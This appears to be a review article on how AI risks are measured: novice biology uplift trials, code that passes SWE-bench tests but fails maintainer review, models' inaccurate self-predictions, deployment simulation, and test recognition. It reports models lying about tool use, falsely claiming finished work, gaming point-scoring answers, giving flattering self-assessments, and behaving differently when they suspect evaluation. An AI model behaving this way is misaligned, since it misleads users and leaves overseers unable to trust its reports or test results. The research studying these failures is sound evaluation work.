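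The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, mainly because they expected novices to do well even without models. Knowing how to do laboratory work may not help someone judge how hard it is for a beginner. However, the forecaster groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The trial is itself a proxy for the risk of a human-caused outbreak. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to obtain materials, but they had only eight weeks. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that models increased completion from 5% to 25%, their median estimate would be 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in completion would only roughly double their original estimate.

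### A large benefit on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit on written and programming tasks. Novices answered questions from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

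On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with models, while experts scored 22%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% without human help. Those models are newer than the ones the novices used, which accounts for some of the gap. But Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, models scored 49% alone and novices with models scored 25%.

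The laboratory trial's odds ratio was 0.78. By a rough calculation, sampling error would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time if the true odds ratios in the two studies were the same. Better models cannot explain much of the gap, because both studies used mid-2025 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

One likely reason is that participants in the computer-based study could submit the model's answers as their own. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In the laboratory, people had to turn advice into physical work, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Success was also defined differently: one correct answer counted as a success in the computer-based study, while the laboratory trial's main outcome required three difficult tasks.

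Uplift also depends on what people have without the model. In the computer-based study, both groups received the key scientific paper for one virology task. Novices with models scored 53% on the task and those without scored 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Finding the paper may have been the main way models could have helped, although Zhang and colleagues note that part of the instructions was missing and that the models refused some requests, which also affected this task.

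The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Working scientists report a similar difference. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

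However, some of the failures in the laboratory trial began with choices participants made on the computer. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. For the cloning task, participants first had to choose materials and a method, which required no laboratory skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt.

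Twelve people in the model group completed the task. That is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so hands-on skill may have been a smaller obstacle than it first appeared. But some of those who chose wrongly might also have failed at the physical work. The models had often given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the older models handled poorly written questions much worse. A new trial could therefore find more uplift even if novices' practical skills had not improved.

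Participants may also have used the models poorly. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photo might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But participants who uploaded more images or used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this analysis.

### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to use

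In software, too, a correct answer is not always a useful one. SWE-bench Verified counts a bug as fixed if the model's code passes automated tests, but a project's maintainers also have to be willing to adopt it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 code changes written by five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

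They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' benchmark scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their acceptance scores. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been adopted.

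Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's standards. OpenAI points out that tests written to check one particular fix may also reject other valid ones. However, METR found this on only one of the 27 bugs where maintainers reviewed code that had failed the tests.

Unlike the laboratory trial, this study measured the target separately for each model, and it shows how test results can mislead evaluators about a particular model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of 95 bugs and its successor, Claude Opus 4, passed on 60, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of the successor's changes. GPT-5 passed on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code was substantially lower in quality. The size of these differences is uncertain because the study covered only 95 bugs and five models.

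The acceptance rates may also underestimate how useful the models are. Each model had one attempt, while human developers can usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. But benchmark scores had already been a poor guide to how much AI helps software developers. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could fix 40% to 52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified by themselves.

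### Old trials and new models

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a co-author writing for METR. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they cannot run a trial like this for each model.

One proposal is to run trials about every six months to check the cheap tests that developers use on each model in between. Some biology benchmarks cost about as much to build as these trials cost to run, so money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run them. Relying on cheap tests between trials is reasonable only if a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after release, which isn't possible once anyone can download the model.

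Developers are introducing new cheap tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* presented BioBasicsBench, which tests how well models interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks, and reported results for GPT-6 Astra. By then, every model in the Active Site trial was more than a year old. Evaluators could run BioBasicsBench on those older models, but they would have only one uplift estimate to compare with all the scores. Even with an estimate for each model, any relationship between scores and uplift might not hold for newer models that no longer make the same mistakes.

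## Predicting a model's tendencies from questions and sample scenarios

The easiest proxy for a propensity is to ask the model how often it would do something. Observing it in a few invented scenarios takes more work, but still much less than most full evaluations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested both approaches on nine behavioural evaluations. Neither worked well, and the models' answers about themselves mostly described AI assistants in general.

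### Nine evaluations and fifteen methods

Each evaluation measures how often a model does something under each of several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a user then insists that a different option is correct. Each condition is one MMLU subject, and the model's rate for that subject is the share of its correct answers that it abandons. Other evaluations cover demographic bias, factual knowledge, and harmful acts such as blackmail. The rest cover picking a wrong answer because it earns more points, using forbidden tools under pressure, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's policies as a customer-service agent, and passing that airline's customers to a human.

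Blandfort and Pawar tested six small or medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running each frontier model with and without reasoning, for 12 entries in total. They compared 15 ways of predicting the rates. They used some of the conditions to choose each method's settings, then fixed those settings and wrote down their main claims before scoring the predictions for the remaining conditions.

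Each of these correlations is calculated across the conditions of a single evaluation for a single model, whereas most of those in earlier sections are calculated across models. A high value means that a method correctly identifies the situations in which that model misbehaves most, but it gives no evidence about whether the model misbehaves more than other models do. A method that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

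| Information used | Who answers, and about whom | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of each condition | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of each condition | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | A different model, acting as analyst | +0.28 |
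| Exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test questions | Other models, each about itself | +0.35 |
| The model's behaviour in invented scenarios | Nobody | +0.14 |
| Other models' measured rates | Nobody | +0.53 |

When models saw only a description, their predictions about themselves were almost worthless. Many predictions denied the behaviour outright. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would abandon 0% of its correct answers in every subject. Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be chance). Blandfort and Pawar also found that a model's answers had an average correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

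Frontier models did not predict themselves detectably better than smaller ones, although the comparison could have missed a modest improvement.

The best predictor in the table is the average rate of the other models in each condition, excluding versions of the same model with a different reasoning setting. It requires full evaluation results for those other models, so it isn't a cheap proxy. But where such results exist, they predict a new model's pattern of behaviour better than the model's own responses to questions and sample scenarios do.

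### Shared behaviour and the model-specific share

Suppose users challenge a model's correct answers in four subjects. Other models give in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time on average, while model J gives in 10%, 30%, 20% and 40% of the time. If J simply predicted the other models' averages, the correlation with its own behaviour would be 0.8. The prediction would look valid, even though it misses the only way in which J differs from the others. (General ability causes a similar problem for correlations across models.)

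Evaluators have to allow for noise before they can tell how much there is to learn about a particular model. Suppose J's true rates vary across subjects with a standard deviation of 20 points, and evaluators estimate each rate from 20 questions. Near a rate of 50%, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The real variance is 400 and the error variance is 125, so 76% of the observed variance is real. The noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation even a perfect predictor could reach, is the square root of that share, or 0.87.

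If the true rates varied by only 10 points, the ceiling would be 0.67. Blandfort and Pawar excluded such cases, where less than half of the observed variance came from differences in the true rates. They dropped 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation, nine of them because the model never misbehaved under any test condition.

Let r_pool be the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and let c be the noise ceiling. Then:

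model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Dividing r_pool by c removes the effect of noise in the model's own rates, and squaring the result gives the share of real variation that the other models' behaviour accounts for. The rest is specific to the model. If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the ratio is 0.75, its square is 0.56, and the model-specific share is 0.44.

The share was about 0.04 for factual knowledge, because models tend to find the same subjects hard, and about 0.10 for picking wrong answers to earn points. It was about 0.97 for breaking airline policies, where models misbehaved in different situations. These figures depend on which other models are compared. They are also upper limits on what a model could report, since it may be unable to describe some of its peculiarities.

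The correlations in the table should be read alongside the share of variation that is model-specific. When models were given the exact questions, their predictions about themselves were best on factual knowledge (+0.43), where almost none of the variation was model-specific. The correlation was only +0.11 on airline policies, where nearly all the variation was model-specific. This may be partly because long conversations are hard to forecast and the models were given only the start of each one.

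After Blandfort and Pawar removed what the other models' average could predict, self-predictions based on the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). But this could also come from reading the questions well, without any self-knowledge.

The evaluations had only 7 to 33 test conditions each. With seven conditions, as in the airline evaluations, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 0.9. Averaging over models helps less than it seems to, because every model faces the same seven conditions. One apparent success disappeared for a similar reason. Models' answers about forbidden tools fitted their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour by 0.21 on the conditions used to choose settings, but worse by 0.11 on the test conditions.

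### Flattering answers

Models usually give more flattering estimates when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower on average, or 9 points lower when they were given the exact questions. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were higher. The largest underestimate was for using forbidden tools. Every model answered that it would never do this, and the estimates were 42 points too low on average.

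Blandfort and Pawar suggest asking models about AI agents in general instead of about themselves. This reduced the average underestimate across all nine evaluations from 19 points to 7, but the typical size of the errors rose slightly, from 25 points to 27. When the behavior was picking wrong answers to earn points, models' estimates for themselves were 2 points too low on average, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Changing the question therefore removes much of the bias, but the estimates are still too inaccurate for evaluators to compare with a safety threshold.

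### Watching a model in invented scenarios

For the scenario method, GPT-5.5 turned the description of each condition into 25 short scripts. The model under test played through each script twice, and another model judged whether it had shown the behavior in question. The correlation averaged +0.14, lower than for asking with the exact questions, and was −0.15 for picking wrong answers to earn points.

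The method worked much better on the ninth evaluation, which covers blackmail, leaking secrets and letting someone die. The correlation was +0.56, compared with +0.30 for the other models' average, so the scenarios probably picked up something specific to each model. Blandfort and Pawar had not used this evaluation to choose any settings, so tuning cannot explain the result.

The correlation fell to +0.27 when GPT-5.5 saw the exact test material before writing its scripts. These scripts copied the original format, an inbox full of emails, but rarely recreated the pressure that made models misbehave. The scripts it had written from a short description went straight to the decision. Replaying real conversations would avoid the need to invent scenarios.

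This success covers only seven of the 12 entries, because the other five misbehaved in none of the 24 conditions. It was also one good result among nine evaluations, and nobody could have known beforehand which evaluation would work.

Invented scenarios may be more useful for comparing models than for finding where a particular model misbehaves. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios where behaving well has a downside, such as having to admit a mistake. Average scores ranged from 2.92 to 4.66 out of 5, and 78% of pairs of models differed by more than chance would explain. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on most others. People rated a sample of the scenarios as fairly realistic, but that doesn't show that the scores predict behaviour outside the test.

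### Training a model on its own record

Models might know little about their own tendencies because nobody trains them to predict their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar therefore fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models had to predict how much more often they endorse something when endorsing it means answering "yes" rather than "no". This gap differs a lot between models, so knowing how AI assistants behave in general is little help in predicting it.

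On this narrow task, the training raised the correlation between DeepSeek-V4-Flash's predictions and its behaviour from −0.17 to about 0.72 on categories of question left out of the training. But the training also changed the models' behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B's gap moved by 27 percentage points on average, and a Gemma model's by 5. A model trained this way may therefore be partly describing its behaviour before the training.

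An apparent gain in self-knowledge can also come from a model's behaviour becoming more typical. On the bias evaluation, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after training. The other models' average also became a better predictor of Llama's behaviour, by 0.13, because training had made that behaviour more typical.

The gains did not spread widely to other evaluations. In a related experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict features of their next response, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation for its self-reports on the behavioural evaluations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

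### When stated preferences did predict behaviour

Other researchers have found much stronger links between what models say and what they do. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five frontier models from two developers at the UK AI Security Institute. They chose 72 entities that a user might donate to, showed the models every possible pair, and asked which of the two has the more positive impact on the world. From the answers they built a preference ranking for each model. In separate conversations, they then tested whether the ranking predicted behaviour:

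| Behaviour | Rank correlation with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 between entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Answering without refusing when asked for donation advice | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on reading questions when a prize would go to the entity | −0.24 to 0.64 |

The models were also given web research and hacking tasks and told that success would benefit an entity they liked or disliked. Their preferences made no detectable difference on these tasks, though there were too few trials to rule out a small effect.

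These correlations are also within each model, but across entities, so the same controls apply. The study would easily pass a check on noise, because two separate ways of measuring the preferences agreed closely (0.91 to 0.92). But it has no baseline from other models, a gap that Blandfort and Pawar point out in this line of research. If all five models rank the entities in much the same way, one model's preferences would predict another's donation advice almost as well as they predict its own. Slama and colleagues could check this with their existing data.

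The correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in the donation results partly measures whether a model gives consistent answers, since asking which entity does more good is nearly the same as asking which one deserves a donation. The refusals are better evidence because refusing is a different kind of behaviour from choosing.

The results on the reading questions are the hardest to explain by behaviour the models share, because the models differed. Two were more accurate when the prize would go to an entity they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. But the effect was tiny. In the model with the correlation of 0.64, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred.

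Holding the conversations separately was an important precaution. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires about specific behaviours and then tested those behaviours, about 54 times per model with different settings and system prompts. When the questionnaire and the test were in the same conversation, the correlation between them was 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.67 for honesty (measured by how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy). In separate conversations, the correlations fell to −0.07 for sycophancy and 0.53 for honesty. Answering the sycophancy questionnaire had apparently changed how the models behaved in the test.

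Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall when the conversations were separate. Questions about broad personality traits did not predict behaviour even within one conversation. Of 88 correlations between traits and behaviour, three were statistically significant, fewer than expected by chance. The honesty result is more promising, but it too needs a comparison with other models, which might respond to the same system prompts in the same way.

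Different models often give the same advice. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 25 models for advice on about 2,300 everyday dilemmas. Even on dilemmas that split people evenly, on average at least 83% of ten models from different families recommended the same action. If each model had chosen by coin flip, the average majority would have been about 62%. The models' descriptions of their own values predicted their advice poorly. For example, models that endorsed thinking before acting often recommended acting on impulse.

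A model's choices may be a better guide to its tendencies than its stated values. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models 3,000 invented dilemmas that set values against each other, and ranked 16 values by how often each model's choices favoured them. They also asked two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about their values directly. Privacy came 14th in both models' answers but first in their choices.

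Chiu and colleagues then compared 28 models' value rankings with their published scores on HarmBench, where a higher score means less harmful behaviour. Models whose choices favoured privacy tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.51), and those whose choices favoured care for others tended to score lower (−0.48). Six of the 16 values correlated with the scores at a statistically significant level, compared with about one expected by chance.

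Unlike the other results, this one is a correlation across models, so it is evidence about which models are riskier. Predicting each model's score from the averages of other models could not produce this correlation, but similarities within model families could, because the 28 models include several versions of the same models. Even if the correlation held for unrelated models, a correlation of about 0.5 would leave 87% of the standard deviation in HarmBench scores unexplained.

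## Predicting how often a model misbehaves after release

Replaying real conversations with a new model also produces a forecast that the developer can later check. For example, the developer might predict that the model will lie about its tools in 200 of every 100,000 replies, then count how often it actually does so a few weeks after release.

OpenAI calls its version of this method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on GPT-5 series models, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026).

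### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of categories to track.
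4. Grade every reply for each category, using a language model with fixed instructions. The share of replies that show a behaviour is its forecast rate. Freeze the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty, such as making up facts or falsely claiming to have finished work.

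Most proxies in earlier sections need a relationship fitted across other models. Deployment simulation needs no calibration models because it samples the target behaviour directly from the candidate model. Its exchangeability assumption applies to conversations rather than models, so the conversations users have after release must resemble the ones they had before.

OpenAI's older kind of proxy, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. To turn its scores into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category to only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed on 0.0% of the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 real replies. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0.

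### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In the harmful-content categories that both methods cover, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). But three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where it gave no prediction because every model scored 0.0%. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 out of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

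Forecast rates were also close to real ones. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors can be about ten times larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

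| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The correlation of 0.91 makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others. Any forecast that predicts far more made-up facts than extremism will have a high correlation, even if every rate is wrong by a factor of two. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and outcome, while using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would have given 0.87.

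Predicting how rates would change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is a harder test of the simulation. The correlation between forecast and actual changes, on the same logarithmic scale, is only 0.39. It rises to 0.73 if calculator hacking is excluded. In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

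### Beating "same as the last model"

Williams and colleagues had registered a comparison between the simulation and the simplest forecast, that every rate stays the same as for the previous model. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66), so the study provides no evidence that it is the better method overall. The simulation did score better than Challenging Prompts on average (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and they do not treat this result as confirmation.

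The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed a lot. Its forecast was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Before release, though, the developer knows only which categories are forecast to change. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them.

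A developer can do better by simulating the old model too and comparing the two simulations, which cancels any errors they share. Williams and colleagues did this when testing whether they could predict the direction of changes, and they were right for 84% of the large changes across all categories and releases.

The team made only some of the forecasts before release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after GPT-5.4 was out. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They later found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which favoured the simulation. Correcting the error raised the p-value for the main comparison from 0.20 to 0.66.

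### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product or because users' conversations change. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own release:

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / second simulation) × (second simulation / actual rate)

The first ratio compares the same model in the same environment on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of the conversation mix. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same mix of conversations, so it measures the effect of the environment. The two effects can cancel out, making a forecast right by luck, as when the change in conversations halves the forecast and the environment doubles it.

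The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they have since fixed it. A developer can look for such problems before release by simulating the current model on its own conversations and comparing the results with its known rates of misbehavior.

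The rate being predicted also changes over time. For the typical category, it varied more from week to week within one release than between neighbouring releases. During a release, OpenAI updates the instructions it gives ChatGPT, which may explain some of this variation. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

Agents are harder to simulate because one session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools, in a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. A judge based on GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session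 for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them. Random guessing would produce a 50% error rate.

A simulation can look realistic and still give the wrong rates of misbehaviour. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the rates were close to the real ones, but this was a check on the environment, not a forecast for a new model.

### Using public conversations

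Only the developer has its users' private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in real use.

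The real rate was within a factor of 11 of the forecast 95% of the time. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but an outside evaluator usually wants to compare models. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models within each category, the average rank correlation between WildChat and real use was 0.57. Williams and colleagues report a similar result for three of the models, with WildChat correctly predicting which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

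The average of 0.57 covers 18 categories and is very unlikely to be due to chance. A ranking in any single category is much weaker evidence, because with only five models a rank correlation must reach 0.9 to be statistically significant.

The forecasts were worst for six agent-related categories, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories, though a few extreme cases probably explain much of that gap, since nearly all forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Forecasts for these categories were probably worse because WildChat contains mostly short chats, about two-thirds of them with no more than two user messages. WildChat still revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although no user in 2023 could have seen that behaviour.

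### The agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of categories. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour such as deception or undermining oversight. For these models, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.973, and they put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

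This is surprising, because WildChat consists of ordinary and often trivial requests. In 3% of the sampled conversations, the user only says hello. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and do not choose between them. The optimistic one is that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour, which also determines how a model behaves when the stakes are high. The other is that Petri's overall scores depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or refusing the wrong requests. In that case, both methods measure general quality, much as many capability tests measure general ability, and their agreement is little evidence of how often rare, serious failures occur.

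The second explanation seems safer to assume. Both sets of scores follow a similar trend over time, so release date alone could put many of the pairs in the same order. Evaluators could learn more by comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's results for serious failures only, among models released at about the same time.

The judge is also a concern because it is an OpenAI model and may favour replies from other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. Sheahan and Carroll had no real rates to check against for other developers' models.

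### When models recognise a test

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and most conventional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of conventional tests.

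Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests. The rate in simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations. Training can make such reasoning more common. OpenAI found that it rose from 2% to 20.6% of alignment-test runs during a part of o3's training that included no alignment tests.

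Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six models respected warnings during long tasks, and compared the results with similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They did worse even though they mentioned being tested far more often, in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

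The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than knowing it was a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought they should resist malicious instructions. In a separate experiment, telling models that they were in a test made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong purpose changed their results a lot. The test was still useful for comparing models, because those that scored better on it also tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*.

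Other tests have the opposite bias. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Because the bias can go in either direction, evaluators cannot correct for test recognition by adding a fixed margin to every score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

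The low recognition rate in simulated conversations was measured on GPT-5.2 in ordinary chats and may not last. OpenAI now warns that inconsistent responses from imitated tools can reveal a simulation to a more capable agent. It also reports more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, in documentation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Models may also recognise tests without mentioning it in their reasoning.

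### Whether testing a model can establish how a product behaves

A more general objection applies even if models never recognise tests. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a released system as:

B = f(M, S, C)

A model's behavior after release can depend on what surrounds it, such as its instructions, memory, tools and user interface. It can also depend on the context, including who uses the system, for what, and under whose supervision. Testing the model alone cannot determine how it will behave after release unless these surroundings and the context are fixed or make no difference.

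In one example, two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other requires the model to collect the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The second system is safer, but no test of the model alone could distinguish the two.

The effect of instructions can also depend on the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues tried four sets of instructions with three models. Instructions to help users check the answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for doing so from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.33. A developer therefore can't assume that a safeguard that works with one model will work with another. The 16 existing benchmarks that the researchers examined would not reveal this difference, because none of them measures whether a model helps users check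 its answers.

One objection is that companies already study their released products directly, through usage data and A/B tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that clicks, retention and completed tasks measure whether a product meets the company's goals, not whether users can check what they are told or who has to correct misunderstandings. For example, OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did well in A/B tests. The researchers accept a stronger version of the objection, that the field should standardise what companies already do.

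The formula shows that a model's behaviour can change with its surroundings, but not by how much. Deployment simulation gives a partial answer by keeping S and C close to what they will be after release. The change in conversations from one ChatGPT release to the next would, by itself, have made each forecast for GPT-5.4 wrong by at most a factor of about 2.5. But those forecasts are of very little use for predicting how the same model would behave in a hospital's product, because Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, outside developers' products and conversations with file attachments. They also graded one reply at a time, so their results cannot show whether a user noticed a false answer or acted on it.

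### Rare harms, new uses and missed lies

A sample of conversations will usually miss very rare harms. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. At 100 million conversations a day, the same failure would happen about ten times daily. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

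Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of conversations account for all cases of some failure. A million simulated conversations from that 1% would contain as many cases as 100 million ordinary ones. This works only if the developer knows which conversations are risky. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for serious failures by changing a model's tasks and environment until it misbehaves. These searches can find failures but don't measure how often users will encounter them.

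Old conversations also contain few examples of what people will do with a more capable model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured.

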